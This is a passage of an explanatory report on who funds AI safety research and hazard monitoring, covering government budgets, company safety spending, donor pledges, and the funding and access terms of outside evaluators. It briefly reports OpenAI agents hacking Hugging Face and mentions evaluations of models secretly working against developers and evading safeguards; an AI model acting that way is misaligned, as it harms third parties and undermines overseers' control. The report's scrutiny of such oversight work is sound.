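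### Safety's share of public AI spending

Governments spend far more on developing and using AI than on checking whether it is safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion of American federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024. That includes $5.86 billion in 2024, made up of $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other agreements.

| Safety money | Wider public AI money | Safety money as a percentage |
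|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million in fiscal 2026 | All US federal AI awards, $5.86 billion in 2024 | 0.17% |
| NSF's safety programme, about $10 million a year | NSF's AI grants, about $1.9 billion in 2024 | 0.5% |
| AISI, £240 million over four years | UK AI plan, £2 billion over four years | 12% |
| AISI, £240 million over four years | UKRI's direct AI funding, £1.6 billion over four years | 15% |

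The figure for NSF's AI grants comes from its 38% share of all federal AI grants in 2024. In the last row, UKRI's £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 is separate from AISI's budget, while in the other rows the safety money is, or would be, part of the wider total.

The British and American percentages aren't comparable. Stanford HAI's American total covers any grant or contract it classes as AI-related, and the health department made 42% of the grants in 2024. The total could therefore include a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as a university team developing a new kind of model. The British rows use two budgets that leave out most of what ministries spend on AI for their own use. Britain's percentages would be lower if they used a total as broad as the American one.

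Stanford HAI's total for British government spending on AI, $454.4 million in 2024, covers only contracts, because data on grants isn't systematically available for Europe. It also counts some long agreements at their maximum value, though the government may end up buying much less. AISI's £60 million would be about 18% of that total, but this share is flattering and a poor guide to the government's priorities.

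The American percentages also leave out some safety work. Counting all of the $55 million that Congress set aside for AI at NIST would raise the percentage from 0.17% to 0.9%. Some of NSF's ordinary grants also fund research on reliability or privacy that isn't labeled as safety work. But even if the true amount were ten times CAISI's budget, it would be less than 2% of what the federal government spent on AI in 2024.

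US government funding for AI may grow faster than the part of it that goes to safety. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, even though federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

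## What do AI companies and their founders pay for?

AI companies pay their own staff to work on safety, and they give money and free computing to outside researchers. They and their founders have also promised charitable causes shares that could be worth far more than everything the established donors give. Most of the money already spent on safety probably went to in-house work, which outsiders know least about.

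### In-house work

In-house safety work includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, watching for misuse and studying why it sometimes behaves badly. A company's own researchers can examine a model months before the public sees it, change its training and check whether the change helped, which few outsiders get to do.

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it didn't disclose how much it had spent on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It warned investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear, and that this work competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

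Anthropic reported computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 in the public version of its IPO filing, filed on October 26, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Neither figure separates safety from the rest of the business.

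The most useful measure comes from Anthropic's September post, which reported that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research computing power in one week of July 2026. For research that AI systems did themselves, the share was 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because when computing helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work. For example, teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer would add nothing to the 6%, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

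If 6% had applied to the whole $8.95 billion, safety would have used about $540 million of computing in six months. The real figure is probably much lower, because much of the $8.95 billion paid for running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for customers. If research took half of it, safety's share would be about $270 million. Doubled to cover a full year, even that would exceed the $409 million in AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving published for 2025. But this estimate rests on a single week and a guess about research's share, so it shows only that one company's in-house safety spending could plausibly be larger than the biggest donor's.

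Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ten researchers who spend a month reading a model's conversations use very little computing, but their salaries cost a lot. A single week's figures may also be unusual, since a large training run at the time would lower safety's share. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several outside organisations will monitor such figures from inside the company, which should make them easier to trust.

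A safety budget would leave out the revenue a company gives up for safety, for example by delaying a model, even if that is more than it pays its safety researchers. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions that he said had cost the company business. Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. Amodei was defending his record, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions.

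### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all its computing, as many people remember it. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then and had 100,000 two years later, it would owe the team the use of 2,000 chips, or 2% of the new total. The wording also allowed OpenAI to provide most of the computing in the fourth year.

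OpenAI seems not to have kept even this smaller promise while the team existed. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

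The sources for the Fortune report were anonymous, but Leike's complaint was public and he was in a position to know. The four years don't end until July 2027, and alignment researchers elsewhere in OpenAI could still receive the computing, but there is no public record of how much they get. The 20% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of the research computing Anthropic was using that week, when the total was presumably much larger than in 2023.

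### Cuts to ethics teams

Companies have also paid teams to study bias and other social harms in their products, and several have cut or broken up those teams.

Twitter is the clearest case of a company cutting its own AI ethics research. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury. The team had found that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white people over black people, and a company might well prefer not to fund research that finds fault with its own products.

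Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft cut the team from about 30 members in 2020 to seven, then eliminated it in early 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it had been adding staff for this kind of work elsewhere.

In February 2021, two months after forcing out Timnit Gebru, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its ethical AI team with Gebru. In early 2024 it broke up Responsible Innovation, a separate group that reviewed new products against the company's AI principles. Google told Wired that it had moved about 90% of the group's members to its trust and safety department.

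These cases don't show how much, if at all, the companies' total spending on ethics fell. Google's reorganisation may have saved nothing, and Microsoft may have hired as many people as it lost. But a specialist who reports to a product's manager will find it harder to object to a launch than one in a separate team, and a budget would not show this difference if both earn the same salary.

### Grants and credits for outsiders

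The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the best-known joint scheme. Its first $10 million or so came partly from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and partly from the Packard and McGovern foundations, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, so only part of it is industry funding. That first sum was also small for such rich companies. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was about sixteen times as large.

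OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Meridian managed the Forum's fund in its early years and has since closed. The companies could easily have given many times as much, and OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project.

Smaller companies have started to help too, mostly with credits for their own products. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for adjusting models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which a company can't take back after release.

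Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) proposes research on whether safeguards can survive retraining. A team could train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, then retrain it on examples of such help, as an attacker would, and measure how much retraining it takes before the refusals disappear. The team could then test whether changing the original training means an attacker needs more time or data. The announcement also proposes training a model in defensive cybersecurity skills and measuring how much it improves at both defence and attack, to see whether the training favours defenders.

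These experiments need a lot of retraining, so credits are a sensible way to support them. Thinking Machines has released its own open-weight models, so it could use the results too.

Anthropic's grants have gone mainly to other subjects. In 2025 it planned 20 to 50 awards of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total, for research on AI's economic effects, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. It has since committed $200 million to studying and addressing disruption in the labour market. Another programme, Claude Corps, pays fellows to work with nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The grants to hosts total at least $4 million, but they help nonprofits use AI rather than make AI safer.

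On September 3, 2026, the day it began to roll out its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). That is about a hundred times what the AI Safety Fund began with. However, much of it will be AI tools, training and technical help, so it may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion and could win the company customers. A water company that uses these tools to find flaws in its network will be safer from attackers, but this won't help OpenAI learn whether its own models can be controlled.

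OpenAI also pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, in work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* names Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI among the first partners. Most of this biosecurity support would be useful against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones.

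### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any company grant scheme. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Observer put the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation's tax filing valued the stake slightly higher.

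The foundation's $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience would use about a fifth of a $130 billion stake. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years or longer, because the $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes outside that commitment. The foundation is still hiring, and its giving should speed up. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million. A quarter of that went to two AI safety grants: the $1 million for the fund at Meridian and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

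The foundation's main announcements show how the new money divides between causes.

| Programme | Sum | Status | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, first grants | $100 million | Announced April 2026 | No |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | First grants announced September 2026 | No |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | Awarded in two waves | No |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 recipients chosen, October 2026 | No |
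| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Being finalised, mid-2026 | Partly |

The health data grants will pay for open scientific datasets. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) says one will help test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. The community grants go to social services, arts groups and local journalism, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) says the recipients needn't use any particular AI product. A count of AI safety funding shouldn't include these grants, though they may be good philanthropy.

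AI resilience needs dividing too. Its four areas are different enough that a grant in one may do nothing for the other three.

- Model safety covers independent bodies to test AI systems, ways to verify that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research.
- Biosecurity covers detecting outbreaks early, controlling access to dangerous materials, and defences such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
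- Cybersecurity covers important organisations that can't afford to update their defences as quickly as large companies.
- Youth research looks at how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development.

Only model safety is mainly about how AI systems behave. An air filter in a school would protect children from an engineered virus whether or not AI had helped design it. Youth research is closer to AI ethics, although a study of chatbots that encourage self-harm could reasonably count as either ethics research or hazard monitoring.

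Zaremba didn't say how the $130 million would be split. If each area got an equal share, model safety would receive about $33 million, equal to 8% of Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025. The real share could be much higher or lower. The areas were still changing in 2026, since Taylor's list in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* covered young people, biosecurity and model safety but not cybersecurity.

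Outsiders also cannot tell how much of this money the foundation has paid, because the nearly $200 million it had paid out by late September 2026 covers all its programmes. On October 1 the OpenAI Foundation's website still directed readers interested in AI resilience to Zaremba's essay from the middle of the year, and none of the recent announcements on its front page was a list of resilience grants. By contrast, the foundation had already named recipients for its health programme. It may have made other grants without publicising them, so the lack of a list does not show that model safety had received nothing.

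The foundation does have people who know the field, including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy and joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He could press for a larger model safety programme, but it would compete with plans to cure diseases, which most people find easier to support.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to give 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could then add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic had not yet disclosed that baseline, the exact thresholds or how the fund would be governed.

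Two steps would bring the fund to 9%. The first comes when Anthropic is worth 1.5 times the baseline. The second comes at 2.25 times the baseline if the steps compound, or at twice the baseline if each step is half of the original baseline.

The difference would be large for a company of Anthropic's size. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company's value rises to $2 trillion. If no other new shares are issued, the fund's stake would be as follows:

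| Rule | Steps reached | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board adds nothing | — | 5% | $100 billion |
| Steps compound | 1 | 7% | $140 billion |
| Steps don't compound | 2 | 9% | $180 billion |

The stake could therefore change by $40 billion depending on how Anthropic defines a step, and by $80 billion depending on how the board uses its discretion. Both amounts are far larger than anything donors have given to AI safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company hasn't said whether there is a ceiling or when the fund will start distributing money.

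The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but the Anthropic fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic says this gives it more flexibility. The fund could make large donations to charities and also pay groups of people directly, which a charity can't always do. But its assets would have weaker outside protection, because American law requires a charity to use its assets for charitable purposes, while a company's subsidiary is bound mainly by the rules the company writes for it.

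Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Mowshowitz notes that the fund also won't vote its shares, so the arrangement doesn't give Anthropic's managers a block of votes to use in their own favour. The shares regain their voting rights when the fund sells them.

Anthropic has singled out only one area for the fund, AI's effect on workers. The fund could make direct payments to people who lose their jobs, for example, but Anthropic hasn't announced any such programme. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

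Safety research will mostly stay within Anthropic's business. The company says its safety and interpretability work belongs there because it has both public benefit and commercial value. That argument makes sense for research that helps Anthropic sell a reliable product, but less so for research that no single company has much reason to pay for, such as an independent test that might embarrass Anthropic. The fund could pay for such research if its managers chose to.

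### Founders and employees

Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges, the new fund and a company programme that matches shares employees promise to charity would together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

The founders' promises probably make up just over half of that 20%. The founders reportedly own about 2% of the company each, or 14% together, and 80% of that is about 11% of the company. The fund adds 5%, so the remaining 4% or so would come from employees and the company's matching shares. The founders' promises are therefore probably worth about twice as much as the fund. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, they would come to some $220 billion.

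About half of the employees take part in the matching programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. If the company matched shares one for one, an employee who pledged 1,000 shares would direct 2,000 to charity. Mowshowitz reports that the company also gives employees shares that carry votes on certain special matters, and that it allocates them almost entirely in proportion to what each employee has pledged. These shares don't pay any money, but they give employees who pledge more to charity more influence over the company.

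The founders can decide when to give and to whom. A founder who holds the shares for thirty years could donate very little in the 2020s and still fulfill the 80% pledge. The founders also work at a company that calls AI a possible existential risk, so some of them will probably give generously to research on that risk. But they haven't reserved any part of the 80% for AI safety, so a founder could fulfill the pledge by giving all of it to malaria research. Anthropic hasn't reserved any of the fund's 5% for AI safety either.

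## Who pays for hazard monitoring?

Donors pay for most of the work at METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that look for dangers in advanced AI systems. Both still need the AI companies' permission to examine anything unreleased.

### Evaluators and their donors

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a program housed at TED that brings donors together to fund a few ambitious plans. The project raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

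METR lists more than 25 technical staff. Assuming a cost of $400,000 each per year, which is a guess, salaries would total at least $10 million a year, and the $17 million of Audacious money would last about twenty months. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that it can't simply hire cheaper people because it needs staff who could otherwise work at AI companies. METR judges the arguments these companies make for the safety of their models, and those arguments increasingly depend on fine details of training. Barnes says fundraising therefore limits recruiting to some degree.

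METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This could cost METR a lot of money, because those employees own shares that may soon make them some of the field's largest donors. The rule, as METR states it for donors, doesn't obviously cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later decide on their own to support METR.

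METR and AVERI both accept free use of AI companies' models. AVERI is an institute for auditing AI companies, and its leader is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When someone asked Brundage whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, he said AVERI had taken no compensation for it.

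Credits can make an evaluator dependent on the companies that provide them, though there is a reasonable case for treating them differently from cash, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it. Suppose an evaluator uses $2 million of free computing a year, provided in equal shares by five companies. If one company withdraws its share, the evaluator has to find $400,000 or leave that company's models out of its comparisons.

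Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their intentions, has relied much more on one donor. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025, and nearly seven times the $5.3 million listed in Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026). By June 2022, Redwood had received over $9.4 million from Coefficient and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

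So METR could probably survive the loss of any one donor, while Redwood would be in serious trouble if Coefficient stopped funding it. But Redwood has had to spend less time raising money, and a single large grant is easier to plan around than twenty small ones that end at different times.

### Fees and the right to publish

Some evaluators take money from the companies they test. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, credits or both. Some decline the offer. The company also said that no payment depends on the results.

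OpenAI had given a similar answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations that had tested its o3 model. OpenAI said it had paid private consultants "in some instances". Neither statement names the assessors that accepted payment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI paid Apollo, which tests models for deception.

A fixed fee removes an assessor's most obvious reason to report good news, though the assessor may still hope for the next contract. Publication terms matter at least as much. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, an assessor's results are OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval to publish them. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an assessor bound by that wording couldn't reveal its own fee without OpenAI's permission.

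An AI developer can control what an evaluator publishes even without paying for the evaluation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol without payment in June 2026, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report (METR, 2026).

An evaluator can avoid such agreements by testing models that anyone can download. METR labels its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement", while it lists its assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. Donations are enough to pay for tests of open models, and the developer can't delay or edit those tests, but donations can't get an evaluator access to a company's internal systems.

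### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outsiders to study how the agents behaved. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

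METR counts the investigation as one of the assessments it accepts no compensation for, so its donors paid much of the cost of examining an accident at OpenAI, one of the world's richest startups. This protected METR from the charge that OpenAI had bought the findings, but it also spared OpenAI an expense that a company would normally expect to pay.

The investigators' time on site was cheap. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. If three people worked all six days and each cost $500,000 a year, that time would have cost about $40,000, leaving out the analysis they did elsewhere. The larger expense, which a company paying by the job wouldn't have covered, was employing people with the right skills for years beforehand so that they were available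 when something went wrong.

The investigators had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More money could have paid for a larger team to read more of it, but OpenAI decided how long the team could stay. After a plane crash in the United States, however, a government agency investigates even if the airline doesn't invite it, and taxpayers cover the agency's costs between crashes.

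The investigators were at least able to state in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood also piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, examining the company's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. An escort accompanied the researchers on site, and they had to use devices that never left the building.

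OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. CNA reported that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, although they had done so in some earlier work and expected more openness in future. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed security details or unfavorable conclusions.

OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the fixes. Verifying them would require more staff time and another period of access, which a three-week pilot does not provide.

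AI companies have some reason to worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, since the best evaluators are often people a rival would like to hire. Escorting evaluators and having them work on company laptops reduces that risk. A right to edit the public report also protects the company from criticism, unless the contract limits what it may remove.

### The November agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The terms in the table come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

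| Assessor | Subject | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
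| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are better than the pilot's in one important respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

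The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety check was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn what was left out.

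OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

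OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also described much broader access than most outside testers have had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

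The agreed work still falls well short of what Altman promised. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work is narrower. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but he is glad the work is happening and thinks it could be a good first step.

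Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, was more critical. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees. He wrote that embedded auditing only works if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The published terms support the complaint about access that he and Mother Jones make, though neither is a neutral source. Korbak is a former employee in dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued the company.

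It is less clear who is paying. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, so its donors presumably pay its staff. WXPR and ITPro describe the other three organisations' access without mentioning fees. OpenAI has a standing offer to compensate all its assessors, which suggests that it offered payment here, but does not show who accepted.

Goodfire looks the most like a contractor. Its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI can reasonably hire an expert firm to debug its training, but Goodfire's work is closer to in-house safety research than to an audit, so it probably shouldn't count as independent monitoring.

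### Incident databases and risk catalogues

Evaluators look for dangers before they cause harm, while incident databases record harm that has already happened. The databases use mostly public material, so they need little permission from AI companies, but they do need ongoing funding for routine work.

The AI Incident Database began at the Partnership on AI, the technology companies' forum, and now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Anyone can submit a report. Editors then check whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. If five newspapers cover the same chatbot's bad medical advice, the database should show one incident with five reports.

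A funding gap in hazard monitoring can make its statistics misleading. Suppose the editors handle 100 incidents a month until a grant runs out, and then only 40. A chart of incidents over time would show a 60% fall even if AI was causing as much harm as before. Editors short of time would also tend to favor incidents that are easy to confirm, such as a lawsuit against a famous company, and leave out an obscure benefits system that wrongly cut off payments.

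The OECD's automated monitor can cover far more news reports with fewer people. The OECD gets most of its money from its member governments, and the McGovern Foundation provides additional support. If the foundation stopped its funding, the OECD could probably keep the software running for a while, but it would have more trouble paying people to correct the software's mistakes. Those mistakes could build up without leaving a visible gap in the data.

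A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs the AI Risk Repository, which catalogues possible dangers instead of events. It launched in 2024 with more than 700 risks taken from 43 existing lists. It stays useful for longer without new money than a list of events would, because a description of how a model might leak private data doesn't go out of date. But the researchers have to keep reading new work, or the catalogue will miss risks identified after the funding stops.

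Donors sometimes fund public records well. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and another $600,000 for computing in July. Coefficient's listed grants to Epoch since March 2025 total about $34.6 million. A database of AI harms needs the same kind of steady upkeep as a data centre tracker, but catastrophic-risk funders are harder to attract because most of the incidents it records are far from catastrophic.

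### When the law requires an audit

OpenAI's agreements are mostly voluntary, although the company says they also support its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, legally requires an outside audit. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to cancel the work but doesn't by itself make the auditor independent.

Unless a law requiring audits provides otherwise, the audited company will normally choose and pay the auditor. It may then look for the least demanding one. Suppose one firm wants four months and the right to read internal code, while another will accept six weeks and a folder of documents. If both audits satisfy the law, the company has good reasons to choose the second, which costs less, exposes fewer secrets and is less likely to find problems.

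A law can limit this by setting minimum levels of access, licensing auditors or having a regulator assign them. The access rules are the hardest to write. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants lawmakers to require deep access along with technical protections for secrets. An auditor could, for example, run tests inside a sealed computing environment that releases the results but not the model.

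A company can pay its auditor without controlling every part of the relationship, as financial auditing shows. Large American companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but since 2002 independent directors have had to appoint and supervise those firms. A separate board, funded by a compulsory fee on companies and brokers, inspects the auditors' work. These rules followed the Enron scandal, in which Enron's auditor had earned large fees while approving misleading accounts. AI auditing is a much smaller profession and has no comparable inspector.

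### Donors, companies, taxpayers or a levy

Under an industry levy, every AI company above a certain size pays into a common fund, and a separate body uses the money to hire evaluators. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for large-scale auditing. The table compares the levy with the other three ways of paying.

| Who pays | Independence from the company | Access | Continuity |
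|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | High, if evaluators refuse company money | The company decides, except for open models | Ends when donors lose interest or money |
| The company under audit | Low, if it also chooses the auditor | Often good, but on the company's terms | Lasts as long as the company or the law wants it |
| Taxpayers | High, though politicians can interfere | Voluntary unless the law requires it | Depends on government budgets |
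| Industry levy | High, if a separate body chooses the auditor | Voluntary unless the law requires it | Steady while the law and the industry last |

Donors are well suited to funding new kinds of test, because they can pay for work that no regulator has thought to require and no company wants, but they are a poor choice for checks that have to happen every year. Stan points out that future donations may depend heavily on AI companies' share prices, which is another reason to doubt that the money will arrive when it is needed.

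Governments can employ permanent evaluators and give them legal powers, but Britain cut AISI's budget before raising it again, and the American administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Evaluators that depend on a minister face political pressure instead of pressure from other funders.

A levy seems the best way to pay for routine audits, provided that companies don't control the body that spends it. Suppose five companies each need an audit costing $20 million a year. If they split the $100 million total equally, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would pay the equivalent of 0.2% of its computing budget. A company that disliked a finding could complain to the fund, but couldn't stop paying or hire a more lenient auditor.

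The companies would still have some influence. The fund would have only a few large payers, so it would need reserves in case one stopped paying. The payers might also lobby together for a smaller levy or easier tests, and they would have more at stake than anyone else involved.

Whoever pays for monitoring, only a law can guarantee evaluators access to AI companies' systems. A levy without a legal right of access would give evaluators a secure budget, but they would still depend on invitations from companies, much as METR does now. The levy could immediately fund work that needs no invitation, such as testing open models and employing editors for an incident database. Few companies will volunteer to fund such a database, because it would be a permanent record of their own failures.

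## How much is spent in all, and how does it compare with spending on capabilities?

Donors and governments put roughly $530 million to $700 million into AI safety research and hazard monitoring in 2025, not counting what AI companies spent on their own staff. The figure for 2026 will probably be between $770 million and $1.95 billion. The range is wide because by November many donors had announced their plans for the year but not their grants. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other lasting assets in 2026.

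### Ways of measuring the field

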